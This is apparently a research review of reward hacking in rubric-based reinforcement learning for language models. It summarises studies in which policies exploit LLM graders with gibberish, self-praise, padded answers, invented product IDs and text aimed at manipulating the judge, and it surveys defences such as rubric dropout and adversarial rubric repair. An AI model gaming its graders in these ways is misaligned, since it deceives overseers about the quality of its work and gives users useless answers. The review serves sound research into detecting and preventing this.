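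Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued against LLM judges in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was discussing process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its work as well as the final answer. Laboratories try to automate this by asking a language model how well a partial solution is going. Karpathy objected that such judges have billions of parameters and "they're gameable". If you train against one, he said, "you will find adversarial examples for your LLM judges, almost guaranteed", meaning inputs that make the judge give a badly wrong output. He thought this might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

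Karpathy described a case from his own experience in which a policy was training on math problems with an LLM judge as the reward, and the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began reasonably and then turned into strings of meaningless letters, to which the judge gave full marks. He explained that the judge had never seen such text in training, so it hadn't learned how to score it. Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but he expected the repaired judge to have other weaknesses. He thought these would probably become harder to find with each repair, though he wasn't certain.

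Karpathy was talking about judges in general, not rubrics. In a later text quoted by Willison (2026), he contrasted programming, where unit tests pass or fail, with writing, which is "much harder to explicitly judge". This is close to the sceptical position on open-ended tasks, but it also leaves open whether written criteria would help.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the same worry into a formula for rubric training. If $J$ is the grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under rubric $\mathcal{R}$, then

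$$J(x, y, \mathcal{R}) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the sum of the grader's biases and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a period in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. The rubric is only one of the grader's inputs in this formula, so nothing in it guarantees that $B$ is small.

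Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly on open-ended tasks, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the reward and studied its effect. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO while a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded the answers against rubrics. A second judge, the same larger model with a different prompt, checked for one feature (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout) and added 0.5 to the reward when it found it. If the feature is self-praise, an answer graded 0.5 that praises itself would receive 1.0, while an answer graded 0.8 that doesn't would stay at 0.8, so GRPO would reinforce the worse answer.

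They tested each of the four features on instruction-following and health tasks. In six of the eight settings the policy exploited the bonus, and its total reward kept climbing while the ordinary grader's score levelled off or fell. The effects carried over to later tests. On HealthBench the starting model scored 42.8. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

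The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers. In the instruction-following task, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones early in training, and hacking began at about step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and hacking began at about step 478. Two settings showed no hacking, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the policy seldom produced the favoured feature by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

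These results support the claim that training finds systematic errors, but they qualify Karpathy's version. The policy has to find an error by chance before GRPO can amplify it, and in Wang and colleagues' runs this took between 68 and 478 steps when it happened at all. Neither these figures nor Karpathy's 10 or 20 steps should be treated as a general limit, because learning rates and the number of answers per step differ between studies. The experiment shows how a policy responds to a bias, but it doesn't measure how biased real rubric graders are, because the bonus was large, consistent and outside the rubric.

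*Rubric Dropout* (2026) comes closer to ordinary conditions because it plants no bias. It trains with the usual rubric recipe and tracks quality with a measure independent of the training grader and its rubrics. The training reward diverged from this measure, and the paper concludes that "rubric rewards are hacked in practice". It attributes the problem to the fixed reward and proposes a one-line change that varies the reward during training, so that a policy can't rely on a simple template.

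### The Meta and Yale experiment

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Yale, tests more directly whether rubrics remove the problem. The researchers used one strong model's scores as the definition of quality, so that they could track quality throughout training. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 scored answers.

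The small graders were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning graders gave a score immediately, while reasoning graders, which had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning graders first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, then trained by GRPO with a verifiable reward that was higher the closer their score was to the standard's. For example, a score that was off by three points earned a reward of 0.89 instead of 1.

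Liu and colleagues then used the graders to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Both the training grader and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With non-reasoning graders, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the grader that trained them. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the same policies rose at first and then fell, and by the end every policy showed severe reward hacking. Larger graders raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, tried at four strengths with the largest grader, didn't prevent it either.

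Liu and colleagues then gave rubrics to a non-reasoning grader. Gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each instruction, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used the rubrics both while learning to grade and while training the policies. They measured the grader's agreement with gpt-oss-120b by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when two judges agree perfectly. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 when the grader had no training on gpt-oss-120b's scores. The gain was smaller after such training, from 87.82 to 89.72. As before, though, the policies got high scores from the grader while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell.

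| Grader in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | fall |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | fall |
| 8B, reasoning, without the imitation stage | 85.99 | fall |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | rise |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | rise |

A better score on an agreement test does not show that a grader will stay reliable as a reward. The grader with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed, while the 4B reasoning grader had the lowest and its policies' scores kept rising. Agreement tests use a fixed collection of answers, but a policy in training moves towards answers outside that collection, as Karpathy described.

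Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness when they compared rubric graders that give a true-or-false verdict on each criterion with graders that rate each criterion from 0 to 10. When gpt-oss-20b was the grader, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. Yet the policies trained on its ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties between sampled answers, and GRPO learns only from differences in their scores. The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, also scored by rubric, so these gains may not extend to qualities the criteria leave out.

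### High scores without the work

Liu and colleagues read the answers of policies trained with reasoning graders and found that the policies were not doing the tasks, even though their scores from gpt-oss-120b had risen. The scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The answers contained text directed at the judge, which led it to give them high scores even though they were of no use to the person who asked. The Llama policy did this in all 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

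Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to give very low marks to answers written to manipulate the score, because similar answers had appeared in early trials. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target the pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The same answers also did well on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing prompts. DeepSeek-R1 won 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 won 92.4%, although both are far stronger than an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The judge, the prompts and the scoring format all differed from those used in training. The policy won only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second policy, trained with a grader that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, again by tailoring its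 answers to the judge.

Policies that started from the Qwen models did not reach such scores on Arena-Hard, so the effect depended partly on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. Still, the result undermines the hope that enough reasoning turns an LLM judge into something like an answer key, because the reasoning graders learned to agree with the standard so well that policies trained with them exploited the standard's own weaknesses.

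### How much the experiment shows about rubrics

Liu and colleagues tested rubrics only narrowly, as one part of a study of judges in general. They used one size of grader, which gave a single score from 0 to 9 with no explanation or separate verdicts on the criteria. Gpt-oss-120b wrote the rubrics from the instructions and the general scoring rules, without reference answers. The study did not combine rubrics with a reasoning grader.

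The setting is therefore closest to implicit aggregation with rubrics that contain little outside knowledge. The bicarbonate rubric, by contrast, tells the grader that the dose should be about 150 mEq. A policy would have to mislead the grader about whether a number appears in the answer, which should be harder than misleading it about whether the answer is helpful. Separate verdicts might also limit the damage from one misleading sentence, unless that sentence affects every verdict. The experiment didn't test either of these guesses.

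The other limit is that gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to useless answers, which makes it a poor substitute for human judges. This weakens the study's positive results more than its negative ones. A rise in a policy's gpt-oss-120b scores may come from better answers or from manipulation of the judge. But if those scores fall while the training grader's scores approach the maximum, the policy has almost certainly learned something peculiar to the training grader.

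### What supporters reply

Wolfe accepts that LLM judges have exploitable biases, for example towards longer answers and towards their own, but argues that detailed rubrics reduce the risk by making the evaluation more reliable. *CARE* (2026) describes rubric rewards as "finer-grained and harder-to-game" than reward models that compress an answer's quality into one number. A sceptic could accept this comparison with reward models and still doubt that rubrics can do what test suites do.

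Gunjal and colleagues' test with deliberately worsened medical answers gives the reply some support, since rubrics helped graders of every size prefer the approved answer. Liu and colleagues' agreement scores also support it. But a rubric doesn't always help, because a bad criterion can focus the grader on the wrong thing. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), at Meta, found that simply generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, by 13 points compared with using no rubric. They attribute such failures to missing, redundant or irrelevant criteria.

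All of these tests use answers collected in advance, so they don't address the sceptics' main claim, which is about what happens after a policy has been trained for hundreds of steps to produce answers that score well.

Supporters also reply that people can read and correct a rubric, as Huang and colleagues did to prevent self-praise in answers. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain on OpenAI's alignment blog that reward models trained on large collections of preferences can learn to reward flattery or superficial style, which nobody intended. Their method, ARGO, uses reinforcement learning to turn such a model into a rubric that people can interpret.

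Correcting a rubric changes only its text, though, and a developer can't tell from the text how the grader will interpret a criterion when it scores a new kind of answer. Adding a criterion can fix an omission, but clearer wording may not stop the grader from misreading a criterion, as Liu and colleagues found when they rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b. Karpathy's cycle of repairs and new weaknesses applies to these misreadings. Supporters can point out that he expected the weaknesses to become harder to find with each round, and a developer may need only enough rounds to finish a useful run.

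### A better judge is still a judge

The sceptics are right that rubric rewards are LLM judging, except for criteria that a program checks. They are also right that a policy will exploit a systematic error once it finds one. Models often write the rubrics too, but the sceptics' case doesn't depend on that. It remains uncertain whether a rubric leaves enough errors to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* supports this premise for the usual recipe, and Liu and colleagues support it for one kind of grader, but neither result rules out that better rubrics with separate verdicts would delay reward hacking for much longer.

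Rubrics can be a form of LLM judging and still improve on it, and neither Karpathy nor Wang and colleagues conclude that they add nothing. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues and by Viswanathan and colleagues, training with the same judge produced a better policy when the judge had written criteria than when it didn't. These results make sense if rubrics are a better but still imperfect form of LLM judging, but not if they are worthless.

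If rubrics only improve an LLM judge, the gains should be largest early, and a developer should stop training before the score no longer tracks quality. Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps and Liu and colleagues for at most 1,200, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400. Steps are not equivalent across these runs, but none of the rubric runs shows quality rising for anything like that long. Stopping in time is also difficult because the reward does not show when quality has stopped improving. In the runs by Wang and colleagues where the policy exploited the planted bias, the reward kept rising after the ordinary grader's score had stopped rising.

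## The case that the gains depend on how the rubric is made

Better rubrics could let developers train for longer by keeping the reward close to the quality it is meant to measure. Some researchers accept that policies exploit rubric rewards, but they attribute the failures to specific defects in the rubrics and propose a fix for each. In their view, a rubric reward works when its criteria include the knowledge a grader needs to apply them, programs still check whatever they can, and the policy does not face the same fixed list of criteria throughout training.

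### Prompts that allow precise criteria

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written from a reference answer worked better than rubrics written without one. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty of writing a good rubric starts with the prompt. Very different answers to "explain machine learning", for example, could all be good. A rubric author can either list the features of one, which penalises the others, or write vague criteria, which graders apply inconsistently.

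Narrowing the prompt can make the problem worse. One original prompt was about what testosterone level is safe for men. A model told only to narrow it produced a question about the upper limit in a named medical society's 2018 guideline. The rubric then required the figure 916 ng/dL and an attribution to the guideline. None of its six criteria separated the policy's four sampled answers, so GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. In two other cases, the new prompt referred to a document that the policy had never seen, and the rubric gave credit to answers that admitted this.

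Zhang and colleagues design the prompt and the rubric together, before training starts. Four strong "teacher" models answer the original prompt, and a language model extracts key points from their answers, each a single piece of knowledge that a full answer should contain. It then picks one or two key points and writes a realistic scenario that requires a reader to work them out. The chosen points must form the only valid core answer to the new prompt, and a validation step discards scenarios that give the answer away or contradict themselves. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports medicine consultant sees a level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. The new criteria included ruling out natural causes, and 10 of the 13 separated the sampled answers.

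To write the criteria, a model compares a teacher's answer with the policy's answer and looks for what the policy left out. Each criterion should state the content the grader must find, such as "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding." A criterion like "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" leaves the grader to decide what is accurate. Zhang and colleagues call the first kind constitutive and the second presupposing. Four graders agreed more closely with a reference grader on the constitutive criteria, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.72, compared with 0.61 on the presupposing ones. The 0.61 is a rough estimate because only 59 of the more than 5,000 criteria in the sample were presupposing.

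A last filter keeps only the prompts on which the starting policy meets between 20% and 50% of the rubric, because the policy learns little from easier prompts and succeeds too rarely on harder ones.

### What the policy gained

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 8,000 such prompts, with Qwen3-235B as the grader. This raised its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.0 to 76.5. The same kind of training on the original, unrewritten prompts lowered it to 68.6. Scenarios written without key points gave 73.6, training without the pass-rate filter gave 69.7, and rubrics written without looking at the policy's own answer gave 71.1.

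They then tested the policy on subjects outside its training data. MoReBench covers moral reasoning, PLawBench covers Chinese legal practice, and MuSR covers multi-step reasoning about stories.

| Training | MoReBench | PLawBench | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.7 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Program-checked instructions | 52.3 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Program-checked mathematics | 48.7 | 54.0 | 65.5 |
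| Rubrics, original prompts | 53.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| QUBRIC | 56.6 | 62.8 | 68.8 |

The 4.3-point gain on MuSR is the most informative, because a program scores MuSR by exact match. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored answers on the other two benchmarks against rubrics, so a policy could have gained there just by learning to write in a rubric-friendly way. The legal results leave this possibility open. The policy gained 12.6 points on drafting documents and 10.7 on giving advice, but only 3.2 on analysing cases, which depends more on knowing the statutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned a more structured style of reasoning but little legal knowledge. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run.

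If the knowledge is in the criteria, the choice of grader should matter little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the grader while keeping the prompts, rubrics and starting policy the same. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, the starting model scored 68.6, and the trained policies scored 71.2 with Qwen3-235B as grader, 71.9 with the much smaller Qwen3-32B and 70.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the evaluator, yet the policy it had graded in training did no better than the others. This is fairly good evidence that the gains do not come from one grader's quirks. It doesn't rule out faults in the rubrics, because all three policies trained on the same ones.

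The test also shows how much the measured gain depends on the evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4, which had judged the earlier results, was no longer available. When its successor judged the same recipe, the gain fell by about half, from 5.5 points to 2.6 on the hard prompts and from 8.9 to 4.2 on PLawBench.

### Adding rubrics to verifiable rewards

Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as a response to the gap that RLVR left in open-ended tasks. This suggests using RLVR for tasks with checkable answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and the comparisons in *QUBRIC* show why a developer might want this split. Training only on instructions that a program can check raised the policy's IFEval score from 84.0 to 89.4, but lowered its score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 71.0 to 63.8 and its creative writing score from 51.6 to 42.5. Training on QUBRIC's rubrics raised both Arena-Hard scores but lowered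 the IFEval score by 1.7 points. Huang and colleagues found a similar seesaw effect between instruction following and empathy.

These were separate policies, though, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on both rewards together, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.

An experiment with a shopping assistant gives a more concrete reason to keep some hard checks. With verifiable rewards only, 38.7% of the assistant's turns reached the evaluator's threshold for a helpful reply, compared with 65.0% with prompt-specific rubrics. But the rubric-trained assistant also learned to pad its answers. The rate of repeated recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%, and the rate of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Zhang and colleagues added five general criteria to target such errors, which cut the rates to 1.6% and 7.7% with almost no loss of helpfulness. They had the language-model grader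 apply these criteria, although a program could check whether a product identifier exists.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) combines both kinds of check on a single answer. Besides the usual grader, a small language model reads the policy's answer and uses it to take a multiple-choice test on the facts of the case, and a program compares its choices with a key. For the bicarbonate question, one item might ask how much the patient should receive in the first four hours. Fan and Yoon keep only items that the small model gets wrong when it has not seen the policy's answer, so vague reassurance earns nothing on this part of the reward, which has a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the rubric.

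The design is sensible, and it is plausible that rubrics work best alongside verifiable rewards, but the study does not isolate the benefit of combining them because every ablation retains the multiple-choice reward. One result counts slightly against the combination. When Fan and Yoon froze the rubric's wording and weights but kept this reward and the other new checks, a four-billion-parameter policy's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's 1,000 most difficult conversations, fell from 13.02 to 9.85. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric reached 10.56.

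### Changing the reward at each step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If the criterion "well-organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary collects that credit at every step, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* makes such shortcuts less dependable. For each prompt in each training step, the procedure is as follows:

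1. The training code draws a random subset of the rubric, leaving out for example half of the criteria but always keeping at least three.
2. The policy writes 16 answers, and the grader judges each one on the whole rubric in a single call.
3. The code computes every answer's reward from the kept criteria only.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.
5. At the next step the code draws a new subset.

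With $m_j = 1$ for a kept criterion and 0 for a dropped one, the reward is

$$\tilde r(x, y; m) = \frac{\sum_{j} m_j \, w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} m_j \, w_j}$$

All 16 answers must be graded on the same subset of criteria. Otherwise, an answer could score higher than the others only because it drew easier criteria, and GRPO's comparison would be invalid.

On the full bicarbonate rubric, the answer that omits some laboratory values tied with the answer that never gives a dose. If dropout keeps only the criteria on the dose, the partial correction, the laboratory values and the risks of overcorrection, the first answer earns 2.6 out of 3.3 (0.79) and the second earns 2.3 (0.70). On a step that drops the dose criterion, the second answer can score higher, and over many steps the two effects roughly cancel. Dropout therefore does not fix a rubric that weights its criteria badly or leaves something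 out.

What it adds is noise, and the noise falls unevenly. Let $\delta_{j,i}$ be the difference between answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $j$ and the group's average verdict. If the code drops each criterion with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's advantage, before GRPO's rescaling, is

$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2 \, \delta_{j,i}^2$$

With equal weights, an answer whose whole lead comes from one criterion has four times the variance of an answer with the same lead spread evenly over four criteria. Training should therefore progress more slowly towards single-criterion tricks than towards broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established it.

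### How much of the gap dropout closed

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with gpt-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, the grader and a stronger evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to held-out medical and science prompts. The difference between the two scores measures how far the grader overrates the policy. In the largest policy's ordinary medical run, the evaluator's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the grader's score climbed to 72%. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600.

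| Policy and subject | Gap, full rubric | Gap, 50% dropout | Evaluator's score, full rubric | Evaluator's score, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 40.3 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 37.2 | 29.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 46.9 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 46.6 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 50.0 | 52.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 48.1 | 43.9 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

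Dropout closed about a fifth of the gap in science and about a twentieth in medicine for the largest policy, but the medical gap grew for the smallest. The gain in science at 8B looks solid, but the medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated the 4B medical run with the same dropout setting, the evaluator's score was 23.1, about the same as without dropout.

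Dropout also did little to raise a policy's peak score, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science the ordinary 8B run peaked at 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that the dropout run averaged later, so a developer who could recognise the peak would do better to stop training there. Recognising it takes a stronger evaluator, which in this study cost 20 times as much as the grader.

Dropout works less well when a rubric repeats itself. In one medical rubric, three criteria ask in different words whether an elbow injury becomes rare after the age of five. If the code drops each with probability one half, all three disappear on only one step in eight, and on the other steps the same behaviour still earns credit. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the evaluator's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six main comparisons,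 although ordinary dropout did better in an earlier pair of runs.

### Rewriting the rubric as the policy learns

Fan and Yoon identify a more basic fault, which they call vacuous credit: the grader passes answers on criteria they don't meet. In one example, the rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives, and the grader passes an answer that only remarks that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a stronger model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. Random dropout doesn't fix this, because the grader misreads whichever criteria remain.

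MetaRubric changes both the grading and the rubric. For each criterion, the grader gives three scores: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the answer and the permitted evidence support it. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outranking an essential one. A language model may also reword one unclear criterion, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts the new wording only if it brings the grader's scores closer to those of a reference panel on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

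An eight-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary GRPO and a fixed rubric scored 70.0% on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical studies, and 7.15 on HealthBench-Hard. With MetaRubric, it scored 76.8% and 10.34. A better algorithm alone might have produced much of this gain, since DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 76.6% on PubMedQA with a fixed rubric, only one fewer correct answer out of 500 than MetaRubric. Fan and Yoon plot the gap between reward and quality under ordinary training, but they give no figure for how much of it MetaRubric closes.

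### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for exploits before training and then keep the rubric fixed. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital, the model can add that Paris is in Asia. The grader confirms that the answer earns full marks, and another model, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still there. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three without an accepted change.

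The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics led in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a seven-billion-parameter policy, the style-corrected win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 53.5% to 56.6%, compared with 54.1% using unrepaired rubrics. The same policy's average score across five measures on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.9 to 32.2 without any medical training.

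Yang and colleagues fairly call this "indirect evidence" that their method reduces reward hacking, since they did not measure the gap between reward and an independent measure of quality. They trained for about 47 updates (three passes over 2,000 prompts in batches of 128), and *QUBRIC*'s main runs lasted 60. In *Rubric Dropout*, with the same learning rate, the medical decline began only around step 240. Steps differ between studies, but both projects probably stopped before the point at which a fixed rubric usually fails, so their results are weak evidence about whether better rubrics would hold up in a long run.

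### Whether the conditions predict anything

The intermediate view would have no predictive value if researchers could identify a bad rubric only after a run had failed, but parts of it can be checked earlier. Before training, a developer can count how many criteria distinguish between the starting policy's answers, check whether each criterion states the content it asks for, and measure the pass rate. Of these measures, Zhang and colleagues compared only the pass rate with training results. They linked the wording of the criteria to agreement between graders, and they counted distinguishing criteria for just a few example prompts. Removing the pass-rate filter hurt the policy, but the filter's limits did not need precise tuning. Bands of 10–30% and 40–60% gave scores of 69.9 and 70.3 on the hard prompts, against 71.2 for the default. The recipe also improved a second policy, GLM-4.5-Air,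 from a different model family.

The advice about changing rubrics is harder to apply in advance. The best dropout fraction varied with model size and subject, and in medicine a fraction of 60% did worse than no dropout. MetaRubric's revisions depend on errors the policy makes during training. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh policy on the finished rubric, it scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, against 13.02 for the policy whose rubric had changed during training and 8.83 with no training. They infer that the sequence of revisions matters as well as the final rubric. If so, nobody could have written the right rubric beforehand, and the gains depend on monitoring the policy and repairing the rubric as training proceeds. RubricArmor tries to repair the rubric in advance, but its attacker has to anticipate what a policy will discover after hundreds of steps.

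The view would be firmer if it specified for how many steps a rubric that meets the conditions should keep reward and quality moving together. None of these studies makes that prediction. The one that tracked quality closely through long runs found that dropout reduced the fall in science from 21.5 points to 16.4 but did not prevent it.

It is also unclear which tasks meet the conditions. QUBRIC's rewriting step requires one or two key points that form the only valid core answer, which comes close to turning an open question into one with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues place their method between exact verification and free judgement of preference, for tasks that have no single correct answer but have criteria a grader can check reliably. The rewritten prompts are not simple fact checks, since the share of criteria that test for a specific fact fell from 66.6% to 37.7% and the share that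 test for a chain of reasoning rose from 5.9% to 24.6%. Still, rewriting can change the question, as when a user's question about what testosterone level is safe became one about an Olympic powerlifter.

So the training tasks had moved towards RLVR, while tests such as drafting a legal document remained open-ended. If those gains are real, a policy can improve on questions without a fixed answer by practising on questions that nearly have one, and developers may not need a reliable reward for every open-ended task. But the key points come from stronger models that already know what a good answer contains, so the method is best supported where such knowledge exists. PubMedQA relies even more on known answers, because each question has a known label and the training rubric includes it. MetaRubric achieved its largest gain over ordinary GRPO on this test, 20.4 points for a small Gemma model,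 but a program could have supplied the main reward there.

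## Are the measured gains independent of the training grader?

Most of the gains on open-ended tasks are measured by a language model's scores, many of them on HealthBench. Supporters take rising scores as evidence of better medical advice, while sceptics suspect that the test is so similar to the training reward that a policy can do well by learning what the training grader tends to score highly.

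An evaluation is circular when it shares something with the training reward besides the quality both should measure, and the policy can raise its test score by learning what they share. The two may share criteria, a grader, or the people who wrote the rubrics.

### How each overlap raises a score

Unlike an answer key, rubric criteria also reflect their writers' conventions, such as how soon to send a reader to a doctor. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes a subset of HealthBench in which 3,671 conversations draw on a fixed list of 34 criteria. In a random split of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, about 73% of the test conversations will therefore include criteria that the policy was trained on in other conversations. The habits it learns may be good, but its score will overstate how well it would do with a different panel of doctors. The prompts also share a style,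 since a language-model pipeline generated most of the conversations.

A shared grader inflates the score through its mistakes. Suppose the policy's answers truly meet a share $p$ of their criteria, and let $a$ and $b$ again be the grader's rates of passing unmet criteria and failing met ones. The measured score is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

If $p$ is 40% and both error rates are 10%, the score is 42%. If the policy then learns phrasing that raises $a$ to 30%, the score rises to 54% although the answers are no better. An evaluator that isn't misled by the phrasing would still give 42%.

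*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes a relevant result from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Under a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training, but it showed no such trend under a strong grader. If the weak grader had also scored the test, it would have counted most of those errors as progress.

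Using a different evaluator removes only the errors it does not share with the training grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that they amounted to about two independent votes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 was not used to grade training, but it also preferred answers that ignored the task.

If one model writes the rubrics for both training and testing, it may leave the same things out of both. If it omits potassium each time, as the bicarbonate rubric did, a policy that makes false claims about potassium loses no points in training or testing, and a better evaluator can't correct this.

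### Overlaps in published studies

Several teams have used HealthBench to test models trained in very different ways. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on one category of criteria at a time, such as completeness and then accuracy, instead of on the weighted sum. It split HealthBench at random into 4,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write medical questions and criteria, then trained a separate reward model on scores from a judge such as GPT-4.

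*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) condensed some of HealthBench's criteria into 29 general ones and trained on those.

| Study, tested on HealthBench | Same criteria or benchmark? | Same grader? | Related rubric authors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, main medical run | No | Yes, gpt-4o-mini | No: a model for training, physicians for the test |
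| Gunjal and colleagues, ablations | Same benchmark, different conversations | Yes, gpt-4o-mini | Only in the run with human-written rubrics |
| Lan and colleagues | Yes, a random split | Apparently, Qwen3-32B | Yes, the same physicians |
| Jin and colleagues | No | No, a purpose-built reward model | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No: gpt-oss-120b, then GPT-4.1 | No: GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, then physicians |
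| Yang and colleagues | Partly, through the 29 criteria | Unclear; GPT-4.1 for the test | Partly |

The study by Lan and colleagues has the most overlap, which makes its scores hard to interpret. Its 14-billion-parameter policy reached 78.8% and its four-billion-parameter policy 71.6%, while the official figure for GPT-5 on HealthBench is 67.2%. Models this small probably don't give better medical advice than GPT-5, and the scores aren't directly comparable because the graders and conversations differ. The study's main comparison is safer because both methods used the same split and grader, so they had the same chance to learn the grader's tendencies. In that comparison, training on one category at a time beat the weighted sum by 1.1 to 2.6 points at each of four model sizes.

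Overlap between training and evaluation does not always help, either. In Gunjal and colleagues' ablation, training on physicians' criteria gave no advantage over training on o3-mini's criteria. Jin and colleagues, with little overlap, report a HealthBench score of 62.7, a relative gain of 45% over the starting 32-billion-parameter model. Gains on HealthBench therefore don't depend on training on it.

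### What RubricHub's result shows

RubricHub reports that a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. This is the paper's best-known result, but both comparisons need explanation.

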